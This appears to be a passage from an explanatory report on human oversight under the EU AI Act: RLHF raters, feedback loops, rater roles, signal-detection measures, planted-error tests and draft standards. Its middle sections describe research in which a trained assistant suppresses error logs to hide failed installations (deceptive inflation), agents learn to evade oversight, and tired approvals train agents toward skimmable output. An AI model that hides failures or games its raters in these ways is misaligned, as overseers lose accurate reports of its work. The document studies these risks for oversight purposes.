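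Article 10 may also not cover most of the rating. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a product is built on another firm's general-purpose model, the model and the system are regulated separately, and different companies may be responsible for them. Article 10 binds the provider of the high-risk system. If the software company licenses its model from another firm, the raters who shaped how that model writes and judges probably worked for that firm, whose duties come from a different chapter with no equivalent of the "free of errors" standard.

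### Systems that keep learning

Some systems keep learning after release, so their overseers can become raters without intending to. Suppose the CV assistant is retrained every month on recruiters' decisions. It ranks applicants with foreign degrees too low, and busy recruiters look mainly at the top of the list, so they invite few of these applicants. Retraining on those decisions then teaches the assistant to rank them lower still, as if recruiters did not want foreign degrees. If each round cut such an applicant's chance of being shortlisted by a tenth, the chance would fall to about 28 per cent of its original level within a year.

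Article 15(4) addresses this problem. Under the original wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must design them to prevent biased outputs from shaping later inputs, or to limit this as far as possible. The Act calls such cases "feedback loops", a term that does not refer specifically to human feedback. In the example, though, human feedback carries the bias from one round to the next.

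The rule does not require a person to break the feedback loop. The software company could give less weight to decisions about applicants whom recruiters barely saw, or randomly move a few low-ranked applicants higher to see how they do. It could also stop the assistant from learning after release, and the rule would then no longer apply. For the same reason, the rule does not cover most RLHF, which takes place before release. It is unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its provider sells a newly trained version every six months, but Article 10 separately requires the provider to check for bias where outputs influence later inputs.

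*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the robustness and cybersecurity rules of Article 15 as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. On that interpretation, people who supply feedback are a possible source of disruption. Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate the training data. Bribing raters to favour certain answers would be such an attempt, but the relevant paragraph of the Act concerns "unauthorised third parties", and a hired rater acting alone might not count as one.

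The Act relies on providers to monitor for problems that appear after sale. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page says that every provider of a high-risk system should have a system for this monitoring, so that it can learn from experience and correct faults in time. The page mentions systems that continue to learn as a particular reason. This gives the provider a reason to order new training, but it does not give raters a right to ask for it.

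### What providers must write down

A provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its contents. Where relevant, the provider must describe where the data came from, how they were selected and cleaned, and its "labelling procedures (e.g. for supervised learning)". It must also explain what the system "is designed to optimise for". For a model trained with RLHF, a frank answer would be a prediction of what raters prefer.

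The annex requires a description of the procedure but sets no standard for its quality. If each rater had five seconds per pair and no training, the software company could satisfy this item by writing that down, though it might then have trouble complying with Article 10. The same list separately requires an assessment of human oversight measures under Article 14.

For general-purpose models, the rules have applied since August 2025. *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires all providers of such models to document their training methods, how they obtained and selected their data, and how they looked for identifiable biases. A further section covers only models with "systemic risk". According to Nannini and colleagues, these are models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations or designated by the Commission. Their providers must also describe in detail, where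 applicable, their measures for adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

Alignment here means adjusting a model's behaviour to fit intended goals or values, so the phrase clearly covers RLHF. But the annex does not mention raters, so a developer could describe its reward model and training runs at length without saying how many people made the comparisons, what instructions they had or how often they disagreed. An authority might argue that a "detailed" description includes such facts, but the annex doesn't specify whether it does.

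The 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its Transparency Chapter commits signatories to document their models, update the documentation and disclose it, according to the summary in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The chapter includes a standard form that makes it easier for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, to compare developers. A recital in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), an Italian reprint of the chapter, also covers companies that become providers by fine-tuning someone else's model. A software company that hired its own raters to adapt a licensed model could conceivably become a provider this way and have to document a model as well as its product.

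### China's rules on labelling

China regulates data labelling directly. Article 8 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, applies to providers that label data while developing generative AI. They must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, assess the quality of the labelling and check a sample of labels for accuracy. They must also train the labellers and supervise their work. In 2025 China added a national standard on the security of data annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, which is recommended rather than mandatory.

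An EU provider might do all of this to comply with Article 10, but a Chinese provider must do it regardless of how good its data turn out to be. Article 8 does not set a minimum accuracy rate, however. In practice, a label also counts as accurate when it follows the provider's rules, and those rules must conform to the Measures, which require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Closer supervision can make labelling more consistent, but it makes labellers less independent of the company and the state.

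### Can RLHF be an oversight measure "built" by the provider?

Article 14(3)(a) allows for oversight measures "identified and built, when technically feasible, into the high-risk AI system" before the provider markets it. RLHF seems to fit because it happens before release, it changes the system itself, and developers often use it to reduce harmful outputs, which is close to the purpose of oversight in Article 14(2). The software company could argue that people have judged thousands of the assistant's answers and that their judgement is now part of the product.

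Article 14(1), in the European Commission's text, requires that people be able to oversee the systems it covers "during the period in which they are in use". A provider may build an oversight measure earlier, but the measure has to work during that period, just as a brake fitted at the factory has to work when someone drives the car. RLHF on its own doesn't give the recruiter a way to oversee the system while using it.

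A round of comparisons might make the assistant more polite and less biased, but the recruiter could still lack two of the five abilities listed in Article 14(4): understanding what a score of 80 means and being able to pause the rejections. The paragraph also concerns people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and nobody assigns the raters to oversee the employer's hiring.

The Act's structure also suggests that the same comparisons should not count as both training data and human oversight. Oversight is meant partly to address risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as the data rule in Article 10. It would add no protection if the comparisons used to meet that rule also counted as oversight. Annex IV also lists labelling and oversight as separate items.

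A provider could defend the more modest claim that RLHF can be used to produce an oversight measure. Raters might reward summaries that state when the assistant could not interpret a foreign qualification, until the assistant reliably flags such cases. The flag could then be an oversight measure, because it helps the recruiter notice an anomaly and decide when to step in. RLHF would be the method of producing it. The software company would have to show that recruiters can understand and use the flags, and evidence that raters liked them would not be enough.

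Even so, training makes a behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. Training an assistant to stop on request is a poor substitute for a control that cuts it off, particularly since recital 73 calls, where appropriate, for limits that the system cannot override.

### Oversight exercised in advance

A provider might reply that this treats oversight too much as watching and pressing buttons. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that a person can also oversee an AI agent by setting the terms on which it acts. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining requests that seem unimportant. She might as well do the work herself if she had to approve each action, but if she only looked at overall patterns, she might discover too late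 that the agent had been turning away students who needed supervision.

So before the agent starts, she writes what the paper calls a "normative agenda", which sets out the rules, values and limits the agent works within and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she reads the agent's records and stated reasons, finds the declined students, and changes the agenda for the next round.

Baum and colleagues connect this to the abilities in Article 14(4). Records she can check against the agenda help her understand and monitor the agent, and an agenda that sets out reasons helps her interpret what it did. Tripwires that return control to her, and her power to revise the agenda, help her override or stop it. They conclude that oversight in advance is compatible with Article 14, but they want it to complement live intervention, not replace it.

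Advance oversight offers the best case for counting RLHF as human oversight, because raters also influence a system before it acts. Baum and Laux's scheme of gates and switches even includes the setting of "alignment parameters" in its definition of advance oversight. But it excludes choices that nobody can revise later: "A choice that is not revisitable within the system's life-cycle is design". A developer can revisit its training by ordering another round, but a rater who compared two summaries for it cannot.

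RLHF also does badly on the three demands that Baum and colleagues make of a system under advance oversight:

- The system must be able to take in the overseer's reasons, and not only a flat list of rules. A reward model gives each answer a single number and no reasons.
- People must be able to check the system's conduct against the agenda. Nobody can trace an applicant's rank back to particular comparisons.
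- The overseer must be able to change one consideration at a time. New comparisons about career gaps may also change how the assistant treats other things.

Baum and colleagues treat alignment training as one of the mechanisms that make an agent capable of following an agenda. They divide responsibility between deployers and providers and give raters no part in it. The deployer oversees the agent by default, but if the employer writes sensible rules and the agent does not follow them, the provider is responsible for the failure. Providers might also do some of the advance oversight by supplying default agendas or triggers for handing control back.

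The argument is philosophical, with a short legal section, and no court has considered it. Johann Laux co-wrote both this paper and the scheme of gates and switches, so the agreement between the two is not independent support. Baum and colleagues leave open whether an employer that writes an agenda counts as substantially modifying the system and so becomes a provider itself. They warn that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control, and acknowledge that current agents do not seem to meet their three demands. They say that if high-risk agents need advance oversight and cannot yet support it, organisations should wait before deploying them.

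European technical standards could still clarify how training relates to oversight. Nannini and colleagues describe a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, and separate drafts on the quality of data sets and on bias. Labelling would presumably fall under the data drafts, so the standards would again cover raters and overseers separately. In early 2026 the oversight draft was still confidential and had not gone out for public comment, so outsiders could not tell whether it covers how oversight interacts with learning. The draft on risk management does require providers to consider how far a system adapts in operation.

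Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may teach an agent to evade oversight. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, a provider that relies on training will need stronger oversight during use to find out what the training produced.

### Whose judgement a rater gives

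Raters who are not overseers in the legal sense might still provide an independent human check on a model. Whether they do depends on what the developer wants from them, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities.

**Extension.** Raters may extend the developer's judgement to cases its staff have no time to decide. The rater tries to answer as the developer would, and the developer has no reason to respect an answer it disagrees with. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers also wrote the instructions for raters and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

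The researchers also chose raters partly for agreeing with them. Candidates ranked outputs, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own. Agreement below 75 per cent counted against a candidate, which the researchers called a "soft" rejection. They also graded candidates' sample answers to sensitive prompts.

Suppose a test of this kind has twenty pairs and the researchers themselves choose the worse answer in six. A candidate who gets every pair right agrees with them on fourteen, or 70 per cent, and falls below the cutoff, while one who shares all six mistakes can score 100 per cent. The test can still screen out people who guess, because they will agree with the researchers on only about half the pairs. But it cannot serve the purpose of an independent check, which is to find people who would notice what the researchers have missed.

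**Evidence.** Raters may instead supply evidence that the developer lacks about a fact, such as whether a summary is accurate, or about public opinion, such as whether most people would find a remark offensive. Coyne places a 2022 paper from Anthropic in this category. Its researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, though they removed a few whose work was very poor. The developer would be irrational to ignore such evidence, but may decide otherwise after weighing it against other evidence.

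This makes raters independent in roughly the way that a second doctor is if they haven't been told the first doctor's diagnosis. Anthropic's researchers also discussed hard cases with raters in a chat channel. Coyne thinks this diluted the raters' own judgement, but accepts that it may have been necessary to get the work done.

**Authority.** On the third model, raters have some right to decide how a system should behave, because they represent the people it affects. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single rater does not have that authority, so the developer would have to draw a random or representative group from the population, and would probably also have to agree to be bound by its decisions. *Jury Learning*, a 2022 proposal by Gordon and colleagues, partly does this by letting whoever builds a system choose which groups' labels decide a case, and in what proportions. But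 the builder keeps a lot of power by picking the jury.

The models also give different answers to the question that Article 10 leaves open, namely what an error in a comparison is.

| Model | Whom the developer should choose | What counts as an error | Are raters an independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who agree with it | Departing from the developer's view | No |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Getting the fact wrong | Yes, if nobody steers their answers, but the developer may decide otherwise |
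| Evidence about public opinion | A representative group, or good judges of public opinion | Misjudging what the public thinks | Only on whether the developer understands the public |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Hard to define for any reasonable vote | Yes, if the developer agrees to be bound |

Developers can combine some of these roles. A jury, for example, may deserve respect both because it tends to find the truth and because its members are drawn at random from the public. But extension and authority contradict each other, since a developer that selects raters for agreement and overrules them when they differ removes the independence their authority would depend on. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the developer wants raters to track the facts or public opinion.

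In practice, instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, their own opinion or the community's standards. Different raters may therefore have answered different questions. Coyne suggests that this helps explain why raters so often disagree, and recommends that developers split the task into parts and choose a suitable model of the rater's role for each. For the CV assistant, that could mean asking people with recruitment experience whether a summary is accurate, and asking a representative group how the assistant should treat career gaps.

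Coyne's most serious warning is about developers that call their raters independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control of the answers. The raters then appear partly responsible for harm, although the developer made the decisions. InstructGPT's researchers avoided this by stating whose preferences they were using. A software company that sold its assistant as "overseen by humans" because of similar training would not have that defence.

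A developer that gave real authority to a representative group would be accepting a meaningful limit on its own power. The group could decide, for instance, that the assistant must never count a career gap against anyone. But this would be a general policy, and if the assistant wrongly left an applicant off the shortlist, someone at the employer would still need to notice the mistake.

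## Models of when a human check works, and how to test one

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, meaning both inaccurate and unfair outputs. It proposes studying this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse judgements based on unclear evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

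A human check works only if the overseer can act on the problems they detect. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the facts, self-control and fitting intentions.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each of the CV assistant's assessments is either right or wrong, and the recruiter either overrides it or accepts it. That gives four outcomes.

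| | Recruiter overrides | Recruiter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Assessment is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

(In a "correct rejection" the recruiter rejects the idea that there is an error. It has nothing to do with rejecting the applicant.)

The hit rate is the share of wrong assessments that the recruiter overrides, and the false alarm rate is the share of right ones. Sensitivity, written d', measures how well the recruiter tells the two apart:

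$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A hit rate of 0.80 becomes 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.10 becomes -1.28, so d' is about 2.1. Someone who overrides right and wrong assessments equally often has a d' of zero.

The recruiter also has a threshold, which is how much evidence of an error they need before they override an assessment. Suppose the recruiter becomes more suspicious after a complaint, and the hit rate rises to 0.90 while the false alarm rate rises to 0.20. Sensitivity is still 2.1, so the recruiter is no better at telling wrong assessments from good ones. If 100 of 1,000 assessments are wrong, the recruiter now catches ten more errors but also overturns ninety more good assessments.

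*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people work with AI, also considers where the threshold ought to be. In the standard formula, the recruiter should override when the evidence is more likely under a wrong assessment than under a right one by at least this factor:

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{V_{\text{correct rejection}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

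V stands for the value of a good outcome and C for the harm of a bad one. With 900 right assessments, 100 wrong ones and equal stakes, the factor is nine. If missing a wrong assessment does nine times as much harm as overturning a right one, the factor falls to one. Stakes are often unequal in this way. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out that in dispensing pills, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could give a patient the wrong medicine.

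Some deference to a good system is therefore rational. In the formal model in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best reviewer uses two thresholds and needs less evidence to agree with the system than to contradict it. So a recruiter who defers to an accurate assistant is not necessarily showing automation bias. Deference becomes a bias when it is stronger than the assistant's accuracy justifies, and judging that requires knowing how accurate the assistant is.

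### Why an override rate proves little

Employers can easily count overrides, but the count does not show how well a recruiter catches errors. The recruiter with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.10 overrides 80 wrong assessments and 90 right ones, or 17 per cent of the 1,000. A colleague who overrides 17 per cent at random, without opening a CV, has the same override rate but catches only 17 errors. A low rate may mean either that the recruiter has stopped reading or that the assistant makes few mistakes.

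Overall accuracy can be a worse measure. A recruiter who approves everything without reading gets the right result in 900 cases. The careful recruiter gets only 890, because the overrides correct 80 wrong assessments but spoil 90 right ones. An employer that ranked its recruiters by accuracy would therefore rank the careful recruiter below the one who never reads.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related criticism that research on AI assistance often measures accuracy and agreement with the system, and so overlooks shifts in people's thresholds. It compares tools that recommend an answer with tools that present evidence for and against possible answers, and reports that people using the evidence tools keep about the same threshold as people working without AI. Two screen designs could therefore produce equally accurate decisions even if one made recruiters much less willing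 to object.

All these measures also need an agreed definition of an error. Inaccuracies are straightforward to define in principle, but Langer and colleagues point out that scoring how well people detect unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. For example, if three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, an objection is a hit under a strict 80 per cent rule but a false alarm under a standard that disregards such small differences.

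### How training changes what is left to catch

Better AI training usually leaves an overseer with fewer errors to find, but it can also change the kinds of errors that remain. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 CV assessments are wrong. Sixty errors are easy to spot, such as a summary that gives an applicant the wrong profession, and forty are hard, such as a plausible score based on a misread foreign qualification. A recruiter checking the assessments catches 80 per cent of the easy errors and 10 per cent of the hard ones.

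| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Recruiter catches | Errors that get through | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 60 | 40 | 52 | 48 | 52% |
| Training removes 50 easy errors | 10 | 40 | 12 | 38 | 24% |
| Training removes 30 easy errors and makes 20 others hard to spot | 10 | 60 | 14 | 56 | 20% |

When training simply removes fifty easy errors, applicants are better off because ten fewer errors get through. But the recruiter contributes less as an overseer, still reading 1,000 assessments but catching 12 errors instead of 52. If the false alarm rate stays at 10 per cent, about one override in nine is now justified, compared with more than one in three before. A sensible recruiter might therefore override less often, and would then catch even fewer errors.

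When training also makes errors harder to see, the outcome can be worse than with no further training. The total falls from 100 errors to 70, which would look like progress in any test that counts the assistant's mistakes, but the recruiter misses eight more errors than before. Removing an easy error reduces the number missed by only 0.2 on average, because the recruiter would have caught most of those anyway. Turning an easy error into a hard one increases the number missed by 0.7, which cancels the benefit of removing three and a half easy ones.

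The recruiter's skill at each type of error is the same in all three rows. But sensitivity across the whole pile drops from about 1.3 to 0.6 when the easy errors are removed, and to 0.4 when some of the remaining errors become hard to spot. A test of oversight therefore applies to a particular version of a system. An employer that tested its recruiters in January cannot assume that the result still holds after the software company retrains the assistant in March.

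These results depend on the invented numbers. Training that removed mainly hard errors would help far more, because each error removed would prevent 0.9 of an escape. Experiments on human evaluators are needed to find out whether real training hides errors, but there is a mathematical reason to expect that it sometimes will.

### When raters see only part of the work

Standard analyses of RLHF assume that raters see everything that affects how good a system's behaviour is. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop this assumption. In their model, a rater sees only some signs of what the system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better given that belief. The developer then trains the system as though the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the training favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

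The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log of its work. If an installation fails, the log normally shows an error message. But the assistant can add an instruction that suppresses such messages, leaving the log empty. The rater then cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

In an invented example, a visible failure is worth -5 to the rater, a hidden failure -7 and no attempt 0. A rater who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an empty log conceals a failure values that log at -2.8, and so prefers it to a log that shows the failure, at -5. The rater would prefer the log that shows the failure only if they put the chance above about 71 per cent. Below that, the comparisons reward hiding the failure, even though this is the worst of the three outcomes.

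Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a distrustful rater assumes the assistant did nothing. Training then favours a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

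The two failures are deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the system makes raters overestimate it more, so it looks better to them. In overjustification, the system makes raters underestimate it less, but its true performance suffers. The central theorem compares a system that raters rate highest but is not truly best with a truly best system that they would not rate highest. If what happened fully determines what the raters see, the first system must show at least one of the two failures relative to the second.

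Suppose the best system is worth 10 but looks worth 9 to raters, while their favourite is worth 7 but looks worth 11. Apparent value minus true value is -1 for the best system and +4 for the favourite. This difference can be higher for the favourite only if raters overestimate it more than the best system or underestimate it less. Because the favourite also looks better than the best system but is worse, greater overestimation amounts to deceptive inflation and less underestimation to overjustification.

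"Deceptive" here describes an effect on raters' beliefs, and the proof doesn't require the system to intend anything. The proof also doesn't show how often the problem occurs or how bad it is, and it doesn't apply where the behaviour that looks best really is best. Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values and a simple kind of noisy rationality, which they consider an optimistic assumption. Their experiments used a simulated rater in small artificial tasks. In the error-hiding task, the system switched from hiding errors to logging them honestly exactly where the theory predicted. The result extends to methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

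The CV assistant's equivalent of the empty log is a smooth summary that leaves out the qualification the assistant failed to interpret. A rater who sees only the summary cannot know that anything is missing. Giving raters the CV would help if they had time to read it.

A developer could instead try to model what raters believe and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tested this in four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. It produced the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those results to luck. They also proved that some questions about what raters value can remain open even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of raters' beliefs. For instance, when an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so a developer cannot learn from comparisons of logs how much the rater minds the suppression.

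Later work has mostly tried to relax these requirements. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines when a developer can rely on a broad family of belief models without knowing exactly what each rater thinks. *RLHS* (2025) argues that any serious uncertainty on the rater's part can cause the problem, including uncertainty about the future as well as hidden information. It proposes collecting feedback after the rater has seen a real or simulated outcome. For example, a rater might judge a career summary after learning what the applicant said at interview, although a simulated interview would be only as informative as the simulation is accurate.

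*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) adds that the reward model can have the same blind spot. If it scores only what is currently visible, it cannot distinguish two histories that look alike now but differ in what came before. The paper proposes letting the reward model track probable hidden states, but tracking errors then carry over into the scores. Under all of these proposals, someone still has to find out at some point what the system did.

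### Tired approvals as training signals

When people oversee AI agents, their approvals may become training data. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that could follow. An agent asks for permission so often that its user starts approving requests without reading them closely. The developer counts each approval as a success and trains the agent to get more of them. The agent then produces confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, so the user reads even less. This can happen without any developer intending it, because users can approve work they haven't checked carefully.

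They label the loop "potential", and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Link in the loop | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Frequent requests lead people to approve without reading | Users' and developers' reports of "approval fatigue", and older research on automation |
| Developers train agents on those approvals | Training on human feedback is common, but Mitchell and colleagues only suppose that developers treat tired approvals as evidence of success |
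| Training on poorly informed approval favours work that looks good | A proof under the assumptions of Lang and colleagues, and studies in which users prefer agreeable models |
| The resulting outputs make overseers less attentive | Studies in which people take fluent text or citations as signs of accuracy; a lasting decline caused by such training is conjecture |
| The links together form a loop that gets worse with each round | Conjecture |

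The proof by Lang and colleagues makes the middle of the loop more credible, because someone who approves a plan from its summary sees only part of the work. The proof is not evidence about whether people's attention deteriorates. A developer could also break the loop fairly easily, for instance by ignoring approvals that took two seconds, or by rewarding a coding agent for passing tests as well as for pleasing its user.

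Mitchell and colleagues want developers to check approval data against independent measures of how well people are overseeing. They also propose testing the conjecture by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident and easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. A strong association would be suspicious, but would not be enough to establish which caused the other.

### Checklists and performance tests

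Proving that a company complies with Article 14 is difficult for the same reason that an override rate proves little, because the quality of a check does not show on its surface. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, observes that a regulator can see procedure, such as whether the company appointed and trained someone, but that procedure is a poor proxy for the ability to catch errors. (Bauer runs a compliance firm, and the paper is mainly about contract penalties.)

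*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two approaches at opposite ends of a range. In a checklist audit, an auditor confirms that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has received training and been told about automation bias. In a performance test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

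Checklists are cheap and quick, and they catch the worst cases, such as a product with no override. But the recruiter in the invented example could tick every box both before and after training, even though the catch rate fell from 52 to 20 per cent. A checklist can also grow without end, since an auditor could always add another item, such as the overseer's skills or the length of shifts.

Performance tests measure what matters under the law, but they need people who know how to run and interpret experiments, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat them, since a new version of the assistant or a change of staff could make the old result obsolete. The paper suggests using a performance test only where the checklist gives no clear answer. That would save money, though a company with excellent paperwork might pass the checklist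 and never be tested.

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, went further and called for randomised trials of human oversight as part of the assessment that high-risk systems undergo before sale. If people could not prevent a system's biases, it would be kept off the market. The final Act contains no such requirement. The expense would be a serious objection, especially for small companies. But *How to Test for Compliance* warns that without testable standards, firms cannot know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement can be defended as the best one possible.

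### Planting errors

The most direct performance test is to plant known errors and see whether the reviewer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries, and suggest that an employer respond to missed ones by giving the reviewer a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. For the CV assistant, a tester could add fictitious applications with altered assessments, such as one whose summary omits a required safety licence. The tester must make sure that no planted error affects a real applicant.

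A good test also needs correct assessments that look odd. *Measuring the Human Contribution* points out that if a test counts only the errors people catch, someone who objects to everything gets full marks. Including a justified high score for an applicant with an unusual career would show whether the recruiter can tell a surprising score from a wrong one.

Small tests can mislead. If a recruiter catches all five planted errors, the hit rate is 100 per cent and the formula for d' gives infinity. The usual correction adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of errors, which turns five out of five into 5.5 out of 6, or about 92 per cent. Sampling error is a larger problem. If a recruiter catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the observed hit rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. With 160 out of 200, it narrows to between 74 and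 85 per cent. An employer could enlarge the sample by pooling results over several months or across recruiters, but would learn less about any one month or recruiter.

Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. They may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so the test would overstate the overseer's ability, and recruiters may learn to recognise the tester's style. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of this kind lose value once they become targets, and that an employer could use data meant to support oversight to judge staff. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates hold steady, and for disagreement that declines over time. These signs are easier to collect, but they could equally mean that the system has improved or the overseer has become faster with practice. Planted errors can help distinguish these explanations.

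Many decisions have no known correct answer to test against. A tester can know that a summary omits a licence, but not which of twelve applicants would have made the best warehouse manager. Testing for consistency partly solves this problem. The tester could submit two fictitious CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, give them different scores, and see whether the recruiter objects. This works because the tester has decided that a name should make no difference. The test would not show whether the recruiter can recognise a requirement that looks neutral but unfairly excludes older applicants.

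### Where supervision is not feasible

Some systems would fail any such test, however good the overseer. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that a developer or deployer should have to make the case that supervision is sufficient for the risks, and that pointing to a human in the loop is not enough.

They use "supervision" to cover both control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, and oversight, which works through governance or by reviewing what happened. Their terms cut across the AI Act's, since they would often call a recruiter who blocks a bad shortlist a form of control. They count RLHF as control in advance, and note that users may be able to undo it by fine-tuning the model. Whatever the label, they identify three conditions that defeat a human check:

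- **Speed.** Harm arrives before a person can understand the situation and react. The Parliament Magazine article gives the example of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, which alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.
- **Poor understanding.** Manheim and Homewood consider real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex software not meaningful, because even the software's developers often don't know what a change will affect. Automated tests and formal guarantees may still work.
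- **Undetectable failures.** Reviewing the logs afterwards is no help if the reviewer cannot recognise what went wrong. More review can make up for a lapse of attention, but not for a lack of the knowledge needed to see the error.

A CV assistant is slow enough for a person to intervene, so oversight is more likely to fail because the person doesn't understand the system or doesn't detect its errors. Hiring is not an easy case for oversight, though having time to intervene may make it look like one.

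Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation to get a rough measure. If a recruiter reads half of the assessments, catches 52 per cent of the errors in them and corrects 90 per cent of those in time, the check removes about 23 per cent of all errors. A recruiter who reads only the twelve shortlisted applications out of four hundred covers 3 per cent of them, so if errors are spread evenly, the check can remove at most 3 per cent of errors, even with perfect detection.

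Manheim and Homewood also ask developers to document, for each method of supervision, which risks it addresses, what conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. Those conditions can change while the system stays the same. For example, a self-driving car may rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, and that safeguard disappears when the passengers are children. Their arguments come from engineering and management practice, and they did not test their framework on real deployments. The framework is still more demanding than a checklist, because it allows developers to conclude that no available form of supervision is good enough.

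### Where the European standard stands

European standards bodies first planned to cover human oversight in the same document as logging and transparency, but have since given it a separate part, prEN 18229-3. Serbia's standards institute lists it as a new project approved on 11 March 2026 (ISS, 2026). The draft appeared on 7 August and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute.

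The draft's headings address several of the problems above. The draft has clauses on the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Other clauses deal separately with disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. For biometric identification, the draft includes mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other.

One clause of the standard covers awareness of automation bias, and the next, 5.5.2, covers testing for it. Testing could mean measuring how well real overseers catch known errors, or checking that the screen displays a warning. Much of what Article 14 means in practice would depend on which is meant. The standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, although it also has clauses on measures that deployers carry out. It may therefore only partly meet Laux and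 Ruschemeier's wish for standards that bind employers too.

A company that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but only once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard. The Commission announced the first such citation under the Act, for the quality management standard EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The oversight standard is still a draft. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on human oversight, and its comment period ended in February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

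To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), which write the European standards, allowed drafts of the AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the public consultation goes well. They would then address any comments in the next version, so an objection that clause 5.5.2 is too weak, for instance, might not change the text that companies first use. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

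## Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

Many experiments have tested how well human oversight works, including one on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participating professionals ignored much of the AI's advice, but their choices still shifted towards its discriminatory recommendations.

### Professionals warned that an AI discriminates

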